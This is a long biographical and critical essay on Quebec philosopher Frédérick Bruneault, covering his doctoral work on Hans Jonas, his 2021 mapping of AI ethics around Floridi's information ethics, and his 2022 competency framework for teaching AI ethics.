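# Frédérick Bruneault: a Quebec college philosopher's career and work in AI ethics

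## Training, teaching posts and the early work on the ethics of technology

Frédérick Bruneault is a Quebec philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). He teaches at Cégep André-Laurendeau, a public college in Montreal, and is an adjunct professor at the École des médias, the media school of the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM). He wrote his doctorate on Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher of technology and responsibility. Since 2021 he has published on AI ethics, mostly with Andréane Sabourin Laflamme, who teaches philosophy at the same college.

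*Cégep* stands for *collège d'enseignement général et professionnel*, which the journal Metropolitics translates as "general and vocational college". Quebec students go there between secondary school and university, some to prepare for a degree and some to learn a technical occupation. In the French-language system, all of them take philosophy. Patrice Létourneau, a department coordinator at the Cégep de Trois-Rivières, insisted in *Notes pour la table ronde sur Le rôle de la philosophie* (2013) that nobody can understand these courses without starting from the fact that they are compulsory even for future dental hygienists and electronics technicians. Very few of the students a philosopher teaches in such a college will become philosophers, but many will use technology at work.

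### Degrees and posts

In 2010, the first firm date in his career, Bruneault completed a doctorate in philosophy under a joint arrangement between the University of Ottawa and Paris-Sorbonne (Paris IV). Daniel Tanguay supervised it at Ottawa and Jean-Michel Besnier in Paris. No earlier degree appears in the note on Bruneault in his 2021 article or in a later English biography.

Two years after his doctorate, Bruneault published an article with two affiliations, the philosophy faculty of Université Laval in Quebec City and the philosophy department of the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. He gave no job title at either. The timing would fit a postdoctoral fellowship, but that is a guess.

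The public record then has a nine-year gap, which ends in May 2021. By that time he was teaching at André-Laurendeau and had his UQAM title, according to the author note in Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme's *Éthique de l'intelligence artificielle et ubiquité sociale des technologies de l'information* (2021). The record does not show when he took up either post. His UQAM title, *professeur associé*, in Quebec means an affiliation held alongside a main job elsewhere, not the rank of associate professor. The blurb for a podcast interview, *AI, Robot rights, and Ethics with Frederick Bruneault* (2022), describes him only as a professor of philosophy at UQAM and does not mention the college. He still had both affiliations in January 2026, when he co-signed the *Guide pratique pour un usage équitable et inclusif de l'intelligence artificielle générative* with Boivin and Sabourin Laflamme.

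### Dualism as the thread through Jonas

Jonas is known mainly for *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), in English *The Imperative of Responsibility*. In it he argues that people who have acquired the power to wreck the conditions of human life owe it to the future not to do so. He first worked on Gnosticism, as a student of Martin Heidegger and Rudolf Bultmann. The Gnostics, who belonged to several religious movements of late antiquity, believed that the human spirit is a stranger in a world made by a lesser power. Jonas left Germany, fought in the British army and later moved to North America. He wrote about the nature of living organisms from the 1950s, about ethics from the late 1960s, and about theology after Auschwitz in the 1980s.

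In his thesis, *Fondement d'une éthique pour la civilisation technologique* (2010), Bruneault asks whether anything besides biography unifies Hans Jonas's work. His answer is dualism, the division of reality into two orders with nothing in common, which he follows through Jonas's work in successive forms. The Gnostics set the soul against the cosmos. Descartes then set the thinking mind against a nature made of extended matter, and later philosophers tried to mend the split by keeping only one half of it, as idealists or as materialists. Jonas thinks none of these positions can account for a living body, which plainly has both a material and an inner dimension. He responds to the dualism of mind and body with his philosophy of life, and to the last form of dualism, the gap between what is and what ought to be, with his ethics of responsibility.

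Bruneault argued against the common "retrospective" approach to Jonas, which starts from his ethics and reads his earlier work in light of it. Critics who read him this way, such as Gilbert Hottois, tend to become suspicious because they find that he covertly brings purposes into biology, recommends fear as a guide to action and is somewhat cool towards democracy. Bruneault sees the ethics as a late answer to an old problem and holds that readers must first judge it by what Jonas says about life.

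Dualism is so broad a theme that it could connect much of modern philosophy, so the claim that it is the unifying theme is easier to make than to refute. The most useful part of the claim is the link between the last two stages. If nature is indifferent matter, nothing in it can be good or bad, and ethics has to come from somewhere else, such as God or human preference. If that picture of nature is wrong, the gap between "is" and "ought" may be narrower than it looks. Bruneault used this idea two years later.

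### The 2012 article: Apel's half of the argument

Bruneault's *Comment définir une éthique pour notre civilisation technologique ?* (2012) begins from the paradox that people need a strong ethics more than ever, while many philosophers think that nobody can give ethics a rational foundation. The need is greater because human action has never had such large consequences. Bruneault's examples are nuclear war, the exhaustion of oil, economic crises, and medicine that can keep an unconscious body going for decades. He traces both the need and the doubt to modern science, which treats the world as a set of neutral objects. In his account, this approach gave people their technical power but left nothing in the world to guide how they use it.

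He still thinks a foundation is possible, but that it requires both Jonas and Karl-Otto Apel, a German philosopher who developed "discourse ethics" alongside Jürgen Habermas. The two disagree about the is-ought gap, the principle, usually traced to David Hume, that no statement of fact yields a duty. Jonas denies that the principle always holds. Apel accepts it but tries to show that statements of fact already rest on norms.

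Apel draws on Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism. Kant had held that we can know things only as they appear to us, not as they are in themselves. Peirce thought the idea of an unknowable thing in itself was empty, because to name such a thing is already to know something about it. He instead distinguished things as we know them now from things as we would know them if inquiry went on forever. On this view, we always know things through signs, which someone must interpret. Because every interpreter and every actual group of researchers has blind spots, objective knowledge means the opinion that an unlimited community of inquirers would finally reach.

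The members of such a community must follow rules, like giving reasons and testing their beliefs against experience. Scientists cannot have discovered these rules by the scientific method, because the method presupposes them. Apel then extends the argument beyond science. He argues that anyone who uses language appeals to an "unlimited community of communication" and accepts the norms that make it possible. He draws two principles from this: people should seek solutions that every member of that community could accept, and everyone should have an equal right to take part in the discussion. Actual discussions never meet this standard, but they can come closer to it. Anyone who denies the norms has to argue for that denial, and so relies on them. Bruneault compares this argument to Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" and believes that even a radical sceptic has to accept it.

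That seems too generous. The argument applies to people while they argue in good faith. It is less clear that it applies to someone who gives orders, lies or makes threats, which all require language but do not give the listener an equal say. Bruneault answers that we use language all the time, so the norms always apply. But a rule that I cannot deny in a seminar without contradicting myself may still not bind me outside it, and he does not address that possibility.

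Bruneault raises two difficulties of his own. One is that Apel's ethics has almost no content. It tells people to discuss, but if they ask by what standard, the only rational answer available is the same principle that tells them to discuss, and so on without end. Eventually somebody cuts the discussion short and decides on other grounds, so the decision lacks the rational foundation that Apel promised. Bruneault thinks Apel's own premises can repair this. If everyone must really be able to take part in moral argument, then the ethics makes substantive demands, because everyone needs the education, health and mental development that taking part requires.

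Bruneault considers the other difficulty fatal to Apel's theory on its own. Technology has turned "should there be human beings in the future?" into a practical question. Apel replied that a community of communication must by its nature seek to continue, so his principle already covers future generations. Bruneault argues that it covers them only conditionally. If there are people later, they must keep working towards free and equal discussion, but the principle gives no reason why there must be any people. He also sees nothing in it that would firmly rule out using up the planet's resources, whatever that did to later generations, if the people now alive decided this was the best way to approach ideal conditions of discussion.

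### Jonas's half: from metabolism to duty

Bruneault turns to Jonas's essay "Is God a Mathematician?" for the missing reason. Jonas imagines a god, borrowed from the physicist James Jeans, who sees the universe as a mathematician would, by following every particle. When this god looks at an animal, it sees matter going in and out until eventually none of the original particles is left. It concludes that the first animal is gone and another has taken its place, so it misses that something has stayed alive. An organism consists of this exchange of matter, unlike a fixed machine that takes in fuel, and its identity lies in the form that keeps the exchange going.

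Jonas argues that an organism, unlike a stone, has something at stake, because it must keep acting to go on existing. A faint difference between good and bad is therefore already present with the first cell, where good means what keeps the organism going and bad means what threatens it. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas supports this by comparing a hammer, a court of law, the organs of walking and the organs of digestion. The purposes of the hammer and the court belong to the people who make and use them. Legs are harder to classify, since people walk on purpose but other animals have legs too. Digestion has a purpose that nobody chooses, even in human beings. Jonas concludes that there are ends in nature that do not depend on human wishes or on any consciousness.

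This does not yet establish a duty. We can observe that an organism works to keep itself going, although a biologist may answer that natural selection explains the appearance of purpose and that "end" is only a convenient word. If Jonas is right about the ends, then some things are good *for* the organism. But a warm gut is good for a tapeworm, and that gives nobody else a reason to provide one. Bruneault moves from "good for it" to "good" in a single sentence, where he writes that human beings can stand back from their own position and recognise that it is preferable for beings with ends to exist than not to exist. His verb for "recognise" is *constater*, which is used for noting a fact. But the claim that their existence is preferable is a value judgement, and the is-ought objection is that such judgements can't be derived from facts alone.

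Bruneault sets out Jonas's reply. Modern thinkers tend to hold both that no "ought" follows from an "is" and that there are no metaphysical truths. Jonas argues that these claims contradict each other, because to separate "is" from "ought" one must already know something general about what *is*, and that is a metaphysical truth.

The reply is clever, but it damages the objector's position more than it supports Jonas's. Jonas admitted, and Bruneault repeats, that the argument casts doubt on whether the two doctrines are compatible but does not connect facts to duties. A follower of Hume can also answer it by treating the gap as a point about logic, because one can say that a conclusion containing "ought" needs a premise containing "ought" without holding any theory of being.

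Even if the existence of living things is good, it does not follow that *humanity* must continue. Beetles also have ends, and a planet without people might hold more creatures with ends than this one does. Bruneault gives two reasons why humanity should continue. The first is that human beings have a special dignity because they can grasp the value of the rest. The second, following Jonas, is that the first duty of a being capable of responsibility is to ensure that responsibility continues to exist, which requires people to whom one can answer. Bruneault notes that this second argument has the same form as Apel's and counts that in its favour, but it also seems to share the weakness of Apel's. People alive today can answer to one another, so the argument shows that there must be people to answer to in three centuries only if it already matters that people exist then. Bruneault had turned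 to Jonas to avoid begging the question of humanity's value, and it is hard to see that Jonas avoids it entirely.

Bruneault's objection to Apel is stronger. Apel assumes a creature that can step back from the world and tell facts from norms, but that creature evolved. As Bruneault acknowledges in a footnote, Apel did consider how moral reasoning develops in children and societies, but he never placed that development within the history of nature. Anyone who thinks value begins with human judgement still has to explain how beings to whom things matter arose in a world where nothing mattered. Jonas at least proposes a point at which things began to matter.

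For Bruneault, the two theories therefore complement each other. Apel explains how people should settle the rules they live by, and Jonas explains why there should be people to settle them. Bruneault considers Apel's theory the more compelling and finds almost no theory of society in Jonas. He also agrees that Jonas's imperative, as worded, could be read as requiring only that some human beings survive. He calls the combination a "substantive unlimited community of communication". He ends the article by proposing to build a complete system that would join the two theories with help from a new reading of Hegel, a task he calls colossal.

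### The move to AI

The dangers Bruneault listed in 2012 did not include computers, but by 2021 AI was his main subject. His research affiliations are the best evidence of how he got there. The 2021 author note lists him as a member of GRISQ, a UQAM research group on information and everyday surveillance, which works within CRICIS, an interuniversity centre for research on communication, information and society. His biography for the conference abstract *AI ethics training in education* adds two observatories, one on digital technology in education and the other OBVIA, which Quebec's public research fund created in 2019 and which studies the social effects of AI. The biography is undated, but the abstract mentions a framework for teaching AI ethics that came out in February 2022. His tie to OBVIA is older than that of his college, which became a member only in September 2025, as Academica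 reported in *Three QC institutions join inter-university network focused on AI, digital technology* (2025).

Most of this is media and communication research. He seems to have approached AI from the study of surveillance and digital media, as one more technology that reorganises social life, rather than from computer science. Without start dates, it is impossible to tell whether the groups led him to the subject or he joined them because he was already interested in it.

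One project that came out of these ties was on "digital citizenship". Bruneault led it, with André Mondoux of UQAM's media school as co-researcher and Sabourin Laflamme among the collaborators. The team analysed metadata from college students' phones to see how the students used them, then set up interactive stands on topics such as passwords, TikTok's recommendations, filter bubbles and the data that video games collect. In their summary for the research fund, *Vers des environnements propices à la formation de citoyennes et citoyens numériques* (2023), Bruneault and Mondoux report that the activities made participants more competent and more confident, but they give no figures.

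Bruneault's reasons for changing subject are undocumented. The podcast of May 2022 ran for more than an hour, but its published description mentions only how to define AI ethics and what the current debate leaves out, not his own path. The closest thing to a reason appears in *How to teach AI ethics?* (2022), an article for college teachers in which Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault expect most graduates of Quebec colleges to face the ethical problems of AI at work, in their studies or in private life. That is a good reason for a cégep philosopher to teach the subject, but it may not be why he took it up.

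The 2021 note lists Sabourin Laflamme's interests as the ethics of technology and its connection with law. She has since added an affiliation with the Université de Sherbrooke. Her earliest known publications with Bruneault date from 2021: the French article already mentioned and an English one in the journal *AI & Society*, both on how to conceive of AI ethics. Neither article indicates when they began working together.

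The collaboration coincides with a change in Bruneault's philosophy. In 2012 he wanted an ultimate rational foundation for ethics and criticised Habermas, in a footnote, for settling for less. A decade later, in *AI ethics training in education*, he works from the pragmatism of John Dewey and lists "anti-foundationalism" among the features that recommend it. He mentions neither Jonas nor Apel. Some things carry over, since "anti-dualism" is on the same list and Peirce belongs to the same tradition as Dewey, but he no longer seeks an ultimate foundation. Sabourin Laflamme has a Deweyan project of her own. In *Repenser la question sociale en éthique de l'IA* (2023) she criticises much of AI ethics for treating technology as a neutral instrument and ignoring the economic power behind it. Either of them may have brought Dewey to the partnership, or they may have turned to him because they were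 writing for teachers, who need something to do in class before the foundations of ethics are settled.

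## The 2021 argument about how to think about AI ethics

Before they turned to Dewey, Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme looked for a theory of AI ethics in the work of Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher of information. They argued for this approach in their 2021 article in the French-language journal *tic&société* and in a shorter English version in *AI & Society*. The two abstracts are almost the same, except that in the English one they name Floridi's theory as the answer and say they will point out where it needs more work, while in the French one they say only that they will identify the most promising approach.

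Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme criticized engineers and companies for dealing with the moral problems of their own fields one at a time. They also thought that writers who took a broader view often assumed a moral theory without discussing it, or combined several that contradict each other. In their view, AI ethics needed a map of its main positions and the assumptions behind them.

### Two ends of a line

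Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme organize the debate around a distinction they took from Jocelyn Maclure, a Quebec philosopher. "Inflationists" concentrate on the long-term consequences of AI, especially the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. "Deflationists" concentrate on the systems now in use. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme treat these labels as relative. Someone who worries about autonomous weapons is an inflationist compared with a privacy lawyer but a deflationist compared with a theorist of superintelligence. To define the scale, the pair describe the positions at its two ends.

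The inflationist end is the "substantialist" position, which holds that technology develops by its own necessity, whatever people decide. The authors see its influence in Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, and trace its assumptions to transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome the biological limits of human life through technology. On this view, if AGI is coming anyway, people can only ask whether it will ruin or save them. The authors call this "panic or deliverance".

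The most deflationist position is the "instrumentalist" one, that technology is neutral and only its use matters. On this view, AI ethics is a search for rules against bad uses, with the slogan "maleficence or beneficence". The authors trace this position to classical liberalism, which pictures individuals as fully in control of their tools and thoughts. They object that it leaves people to protect themselves, for example by clicking "I agree". They find milder forms of deflationism in Maclure, in the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, and in the Moral Machine, a website on which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should hit.

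They admit that few people defend either extreme. They are interested in how the extremes shape more moderate views, which they express in a formula, P = E + T. A position in AI ethics (P) combines an ethical theory (E) with a philosophy of technology (T). If E stays the same and T changes, the result is a different position, P′ = E + T′. They conclude that T does far more than E to separate the camps. For example, two consequentialists can agree that the best act is the one with the best results, yet one may work on controlling a superintelligence while the other works on biased hiring software.

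This explains a good deal, but T includes both a philosophical view about whether technology is neutral and whether people control it, and a forecast of what AI will be able to do. In 2018, Maclure and a co-author set aside the scenario of machines destroying humanity because they judged it too improbable to be central. People could dispute that estimate of probability while agreeing on every question in the philosophy of technology.

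The evidence that Bostrom is close to determinism is also thin. The quoted passage is conditional: *if* people keep up scientific and technological efforts, they will eventually develop everything that can be developed. Someone who believes this can also believe that people could stop. In *Including a Social Perspective In AI Ethics*, Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault (2023) classify as inflationist a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. But asking for a pause makes little sense if nobody can stop the process. *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay in defence of thinking ahead about advanced AI, also rejects the charge of determinism and limits the exercise to futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now.

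E also matters more than the formula suggests. Their 2023 paper describes the substantialist attitude as "strong long termism". Longtermism is a moral view about how much people in the distant future count, so it belongs under E. Anyone who holds it has a reason to work on reducing even a small chance of human extinction. Someone who gives future people less weight may agree on the odds and still work on something else.

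A single line also hides a distinction that the philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg had drawn by asking two separate questions. Éric Martin, who taught at the Cégep Saint-Jean-sur-Richelieu, reproduces Feenberg's scheme in *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0* (2021), an attack on AI ethics.

| | Technology follows its own course | People can control technology |
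|---|---|---|
| **Technology is neutral** | Determinism | Instrumentalism |
| **Technology carries values** | Substantialism | Critical theory |

Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme merge the two boxes on the left, determinism and substantialism. Kurzweil expects technical progress to make people better off, so in Feenberg's terms he looks more like a determinist than a substantialist. The box at the bottom right has no place of its own on their line, although it is close to the position they want to reach. It combines the substantialist's belief that technology carries values with the instrumentalist's belief that people can direct it, so it is not a midpoint between the extremes.

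### "Ethics as usual"

Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme argue that both camps apply the classical ethical theories (duty-based ethics, consequentialism and virtue ethics) to AI without revising them. They call this "ethics as usual", after "business as usual". The two extremes also reinforce each other. Instrumentalists point to the substantialists' speculation to justify staying with practical problems, and substantialists point to the narrowness of those problems to justify speculating. The authors think each side's complaint about the other is partly right.

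The charge of "ethics as usual" is the article's most original claim, and it has the least support. The authors say they have no room to go over the flaws of the classical theories, which they describe as well known and debated by philosophers for decades or centuries. They also cite Jonas's call to rethink ethics because technology has enlarged what people can do. But an old dispute between Kantians and utilitarians does not show that either theory gives bad answers about AI.

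There is some reason to think the usual standards would work well if people applied them. *Politics by Automatic Means?*, a critique of AI ethics at work, warns that people who regard AI as unlike any earlier technology may treat earlier ways of thinking as irrelevant. One of its examples is a neural network that researchers trained on Los Angeles police data to identify gang-related crimes from only four data points. A gang database that heavily influenced those data later turned out to be inaccurate and to contain entries that officers had manipulated. People can object to this without a new moral theory. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme could reply that they want to revise the classical theories, not discard them, but then they need a case in which the unrevised theories fail.

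They set three conditions for a satisfactory AI ethics:

1. It should be reasonably deflationist and avoid both extremes.
2. It should place ethical problems in the social and political setting of societies where digital technology is everywhere.
3. It should rethink the classical moral theories and give a coherent account of its own foundations.

They find plenty of recent work that avoids the extremes and a good deal that considers society, but little that tries to revise moral theory. They argue that Floridi does all three.

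### Floridi's information ethics

Floridi begins with four challenges to the idea that human beings have a special place. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin put people among the other animals, and Freud denied that they are masters of their own minds. The digital revolution is the fourth, because people have built machines that also create and manipulate information. Societies once used information technology mainly to record events, and now depend on it to function. Floridi calls the resulting mixture of online and offline life "onlife". Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme think this view meets the first condition because it treats AI as disruptive without assuming that AGI is near.

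Floridi's moral theory starts from whatever an action affects, which he calls the "patient". He counts everything that exists as a patient, since everything has some informational structure. Each thing has some value according to how organised it is, but this value is not absolute. Human beings may have a special status, perhaps an absolute one, because they create and understand meaning.

The authors contrast this with classical theories that judge the agent or the act. The contrast is sharper with virtue ethics than with consequentialism, since a utilitarian also judges an act by its effects on others. Floridi differs from the utilitarian mainly by also counting effects on things that cannot feel.

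What counts as harm is "informational entropy", the disorganisation of information in the "infosphere", which is Floridi's name for the whole informational environment. Its opposite is "informational flourishing". Four principles follow, which he numbers from zero in imitation of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics:

- 0: one must not cause informational entropy.
- 1: one must prevent it.
- 2: one must remove it.
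- 3: one must promote informational flourishing.

An assessor can apply these principles at several "levels of abstraction", from a single person to a group, a society or successive generations. The choice of level matters because a recommendation algorithm, for example, could suit each of its users and still leave a society badly informed. Floridi also asks what kind of environment present decisions will leave to later generations, a question close to Bruneault's earlier interests.

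### Does it help to decide cases?

The authors' main example is privacy. Floridi holds that a person's data partly make up who that person is, so using them to the person's detriment is more like kidnapping than theft. People usually describe the unwanted collection of personal data as theft, which treats the data as property.

The comparison is partly right. I can sell my bicycle and give up any say over it, but I cannot sell myself in the same way. If data are more like the self than like the bicycle, signing a form does not settle what a company may do with them, which supports the authors' complaint that instrumentalists rely too heavily on consent. But a kidnapped person is no longer free to leave, while someone whose data a company has copied may notice nothing. The comparison would also condemn legitimate uses of personal information. A journalist who exposes a minister's bribes uses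 information about the minister to the minister's detriment, and this is not comparable to kidnapping. To tell the journalist from the data broker, we have to consider the public interest, power and the reasonable expectations of the people concerned, as other ethicists do.

The privacy argument also doesn't use Floridi's most unusual claim, that everything has some value. It needs only the premise that information partly constitutes *people*. Where the wider claim does apply, it seems to make the right answer harder to reach. Suppose a company has built a well-organised database of faces from photographs taken without permission. Deleting the database destroys informational structure, so principle 0 gives a reason against it. Floridi can answer that this value is not absolute and that the people in the photographs matter more. That is surely right, but then the special status of human beings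 decides the case, and an ordinary defender of human rights would reach the same answer more directly.

It is harder still when human interests conflict. A hospital may want to use old patient records to train a system that detects cancer. Using the records could help future patients flourish, but keeping them private protects the people they describe. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme offer no measure of entropy or flourishing to compare the two options.

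A more modest reading avoids this objection. *Digital Technologies, Ethical Questions, and the Need of an Informational Framework*, a sympathetic account, presents information ethics as a way of setting out a problem before judging it, rather than as a rival to other moral theories. The analyst first asks whether information is the resource, the product or the target in the case, which agents are involved and how they created the situation, and only then asks what is right or wrong. This is sensible advice, and it would improve many discussions of the hospital records. But someone still has to make the judgement. If the classical theories supply it, the result is the usual ethics with a better description of the facts, and Floridi has not met the third condition in the strong sense that the authors want.

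Other critics object to Floridi's use of principles. *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* takes as an example a paper in which Floridi and Josh Cowls compared six sets of AI guidelines, found that they overlapped, and proposed a framework of the shared principles plus one more. They wanted policymakers around the world to build on it. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme had criticised "ethics as usual" for producing lists of general principles that are hard to put into practice, so it is awkward that their preferred theorist helped to write one. The list suggests that adopting information ethics does not stop people from writing such lists, though it does not refute the theory.

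Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault did not drop Floridi's approach at once. In *Droit et soft ethics dans l'encadrement normatif de l'IA* (2022), they still credit him with answering some weaknesses of the classical theories, although by then they were working from pragmatism and saw his approach as close to it.

### Martin's charge that AI ethics legitimates AI

Martin thinks AI ethics does harm. Drawing on the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis and the Quebec sociologist Michel Freitag, he argues that ethicists get involved after governments and companies have already decided to develop AI. They discuss how to program a self-driving car but never whether to build one. Their principles are too abstract to stop anything, but they reassure the public, which makes the technology easier to accept. He notes that Montréal International, an agency that seeks foreign investors, advertises the city's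 concern for ethics to attract AI companies.

Those he criticises by name include Maclure, the Montreal Declaration and its organiser Marc-Antoine Dilhac, and UNESCO. He does not mention Bruneault or Sabourin Laflamme, and he first presented the core of his argument before their article, in a November 2019 talk with Maxime Ouellet. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme cite both Freitag and Ouellet as allies of the political critique they want AI ethics to include.

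Martin's evidence supports part of his case. An investment agency's brochure shows that ethics is useful for marketing, but not that it has weakened public opposition. A better example, which he puts in a footnote, is the COVID-19 tracing app proposed by the Montreal AI institute Mila. An ethicist who advised Mila was impressed by how the app protected privacy. The federal government rejected it because, according to Martin, it would have gathered location data and a great deal of health data. Martin adds there that Maclure, one of the people he criticizes, afterwards became less optimistic about Mila.

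Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme agree with much of this. They too reject the idea that technology is neutral, distrust lists of principles and object to the liberal picture of the individual. They call the political critique of AI "essential" and too often neglected, but say they have no space for the whole section it deserves. They summarise Floridi's own political ideas in one sentence, as a new definition of power, the loosening of ties to territory, the separation of identity from coherence, and the continual questioning of consent. This shows that information ethics is compatible with a political critique, but the second condition seems to require more than that. Martin's complaint applies to them on this point, although he was not writing about them.

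In 2022 Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault answered the general accusation, without citing Martin. They grant that companies use ethics for public relations, which critics call "ethics washing". But they regret the "ethics bashing" that has followed, because the law determines only what is permitted, and someone must still judge whether a permitted system is desirable. An ethicist who makes that judgment can reject a system, which Martin thinks ethicists never do. But the ethicist still judges one system at a time, while Martin wants citizens to decide whether society should pursue AI at all.

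### The premise about AGI

Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme held that AGI was not feasible with the technology of 2021 or any foreseeable in the near future. They cited two books for this, one by Pedro Domingos from 2015 and one by Floridi from 1999. They also reported, with some approval, the deflationist argument that AGI is not technically possible because researchers gave up on symbolic AI, which tried to reproduce thought with explicit rules. That conclusion does not follow, because researchers may find another way to build AGI.

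The 2021 article lists Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal deep-learning researcher, among those whose views echo deflationism, but he has since moved away from that position. In *Superintelligence*, a reply to a press article of January 2022, he still wrote that the best researchers could not seriously make predictions about AI overtaking the human brain. His later *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* argued that an AI could become a major threat without being completely general or better than people at every task. If so, catastrophic risk is not limited to AGI, and deflationists who study existing systems may have to deal with it too. *Interdisciplinary Dialogues*, a publication supported by Quebec's public research fund, reports that AI's growing capabilities lead Bengio to think it could reach human levels of intelligence.

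Much of the 2021 argument holds without the premise. The case against seeing technology as neutral, the demand for social context and the discussion of privacy don't depend on when AGI arrives, and more capable AI might even strengthen the call to rethink moral theory. The first condition is more vulnerable, because how deflationist it is "reasonable" to be depends on the forecast. The special place that Floridi gives to human beings is also more vulnerable. If it rests on their ability to create and understand meaning, a machine with the same ability would have a claim to it.

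The article also gives existential risk less attention than one might expect from Bruneault. In 2012 he rejected Apel's ethics as insufficient on its own because it gave no reason why human beings must exist in the future. The 2021 article mentions the possible end of humanity only as a worry of the inflationists, and Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme do not ask how likely it would have to be before a deflationist should take it seriously.

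They returned to the subject once, in their 2023 paper, where they observed that inflationist concerns had "dramatically resurfaced" with GPT-4 and its competitors after deflationists had dominated the debate for several years. They did not say whether these models changed their own view of AGI, and no later statement by Bruneault on the question has been found.

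## The 2022 framework for teaching AI ethics

Less than a year after recommending Floridi's theory, Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme turned to what students should be able to do after studying AI ethics. With Mondoux, they set out a competency framework in *Former à l'éthique de l'IA en enseignement supérieur* (2022). Such a framework defines an ability and divides it into parts so that teachers can plan courses around it. The Pôle montréalais d'enseignement supérieur en intelligence artificielle (PIA), which supports AI education in Montreal's colleges and universities, paid for the work.

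The three authors had found that health, law, computing and philosophy departments each taught AI ethics differently, with no agreement on what a complete course should contain. They wrote the framework for programme heads, teachers and educational advisers in colleges and universities, who could use it for a whole course, a module in another course or extracurricular training. They thought companies and the civil service might use it too.

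### How the authors made it

They began with a literature review. Little had been published on teaching AI ethics, so they also drew on the older literature about teaching computer ethics. They then searched the websites of Quebec's colleges and universities for courses and found few, though many were recent. Next, they interviewed 26 people individually about what they taught, how they taught it and what students should learn. They tested drafts at a workshop with Éductive, an organisation that supports college teachers, and at another with OBVIA researchers.

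The 26 interviewees came from philosophy, law, computer science, engineering, public health, communication, management and politics. They included Maclure and Feenberg, whose distinctions had shaped the 2021 debate. Only one interviewee lists a college affiliation, and the authors interviewed no one as a student. The framework therefore reflects university experts' views of what makes a student competent more than college teachers' experience of what they can teach.

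### Three components of ethical competence

In Bruneault and colleagues' view, an ethically competent person needs to know some moral theory, follow some set rules and absorb some of the duties of a profession, but must also be able to ask whether the rules are good ones. They adapt a definition from a 2017 book by Lacroix, Marchildon and Bégin (Allison Marchildon was also one of the 26 interviewees) and define competence in AI ethics as the ability to act autonomously and responsibly in ethical situations involving AI systems, by voluntarily drawing on suitable internal and external resources. Internal resources include knowledge and motivation, and external ones are social.

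The paper's examples include YouTube's recommendations, COVID-19 tracing apps and predictive policing. Hiring software is also a good illustration, though it isn't one of the paper's examples. Suppose a large employer buys a program that scores job applicants. The program has learned from the CVs of past employees and the ratings their managers gave them, and a recruiter interviews only the top scorers.

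*Ethical sensitivity* is the capacity to experience a disturbance in what one is doing. Bruneault and his co-authors stress that this is harder than it sounds. In the recruiter's case, the list arrives on time, and the rejected applicants don't complain because they don't know why they failed. The recruiter has to be bothered by something that causes no trouble at work, such as almost nobody with a career gap getting an interview.

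*Reflexive capacities* allow a person to understand the disturbance and find a response, which may have to be inventive. They include looking at one's own habits. For example, the recruiter might realise that they stopped reading low-scoring CVs soon after the program arrived.

*Dialogical capacities* are those a person needs to deal with other people: attention to how those people experience a situation, the ability to discuss it with them and willingness to answer to them for one's actions. Students must state a position, test it against other positions and work out together what to do.

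These are not successive steps, because the recruiter won't notice the career gaps without already paying attention to the people the program turned away.

### Four fields, and the hiring program in each

The authors then name four fields in which students exercise these capacities.

The *technical* field requires a basic, up-to-date understanding of how AI systems work. It also covers the relationship between people and technology, including reasons to doubt that technology is neutral. The authors warn against "very hypothetical" ethical questions, which they think distract from existing problems and those foreseeable from recent developments. This brings the deflationism of the 2021 article into the curriculum. The boundary between hypothetical and foreseeable questions has moved quickly since then. The framework came out nine months before ChatGPT, and none of its worked examples involves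 a chatbot.

The field of *moral dilemmas* covers conflicts between values such as autonomy, privacy, safety and fairness. Most of these dilemmas are much older than AI, but Bruneault and his co-authors think AI also raises new ones, such as those over whether anyone can explain or trace a system's decision. In this field, students also learn the main moral theories and their limits.

The *sociotechnical context* includes inequality, discrimination, the balance of power between those who make AI systems and those subject to them, and environmental harm. The last field, *complementary normative frameworks*, covers national and international law, AI charters and professional codes.

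Three components in each of four fields give twelve "dimensions" of competence. The following table applies them to the hiring program. The dimensions come from the framework, but the table's contents are an illustration.

| | Sensitivity | Reflexive capacities | Dialogical capacities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical aspects** | Notices that people with career gaps rarely score well | Finds out what data the program learned from and whether a gap lowers the score | Explains this to managers who think the score is objective, and hears the vendor's account |
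| **Moral dilemmas** | Sees that fast, uniform screening may be unfair to people who stopped work to care for a child | Weighs fairness against privacy, because a test for bias may need data on sex, health or family | Compares this view with those of applicants and of colleagues who would have to read every CV |
| **Sociotechnical context** | Notices that applicants can't refuse the screening | Asks whose careers the program treats as the model, and what happens if many employers buy it | Discusses with staff and applicants whom a change would help or harm |
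| **Normative frameworks** | Recognises that discrimination and privacy laws apply | Compares the laws, the professional code and the company's AI charter, and looks for conflicts | States which norm should come first and why, then agrees on a procedure with others |

Bruneault and colleagues insist that nobody can handle the fields separately, and the example supports them. If the vendor stops the program from using career gaps, the program may still infer them from graduation and employment dates, so the technical fix doesn't end the moral problem. The law may not end it either. Since 2023, a Quebec business that makes a decision about someone exclusively by automated means has had to inform that person. But a recruiter who approves the program's list without reading the CVs could argue that a human made the decision.

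The grid makes it harder to overlook a question, but two students who work through every cell could still disagree about whether the employer should keep the program.

### What pragmatism changes in a classroom

The authors accept this because they work from the pragmatism of Peirce, William James and Dewey. Dewey held that people start to think when something interrupts their usual way of acting. They then inquire into what is wrong, try out ideas and keep those that resolve the difficulty. Ethical sensitivity, as the framework defines it, is the first step of such an inquiry.

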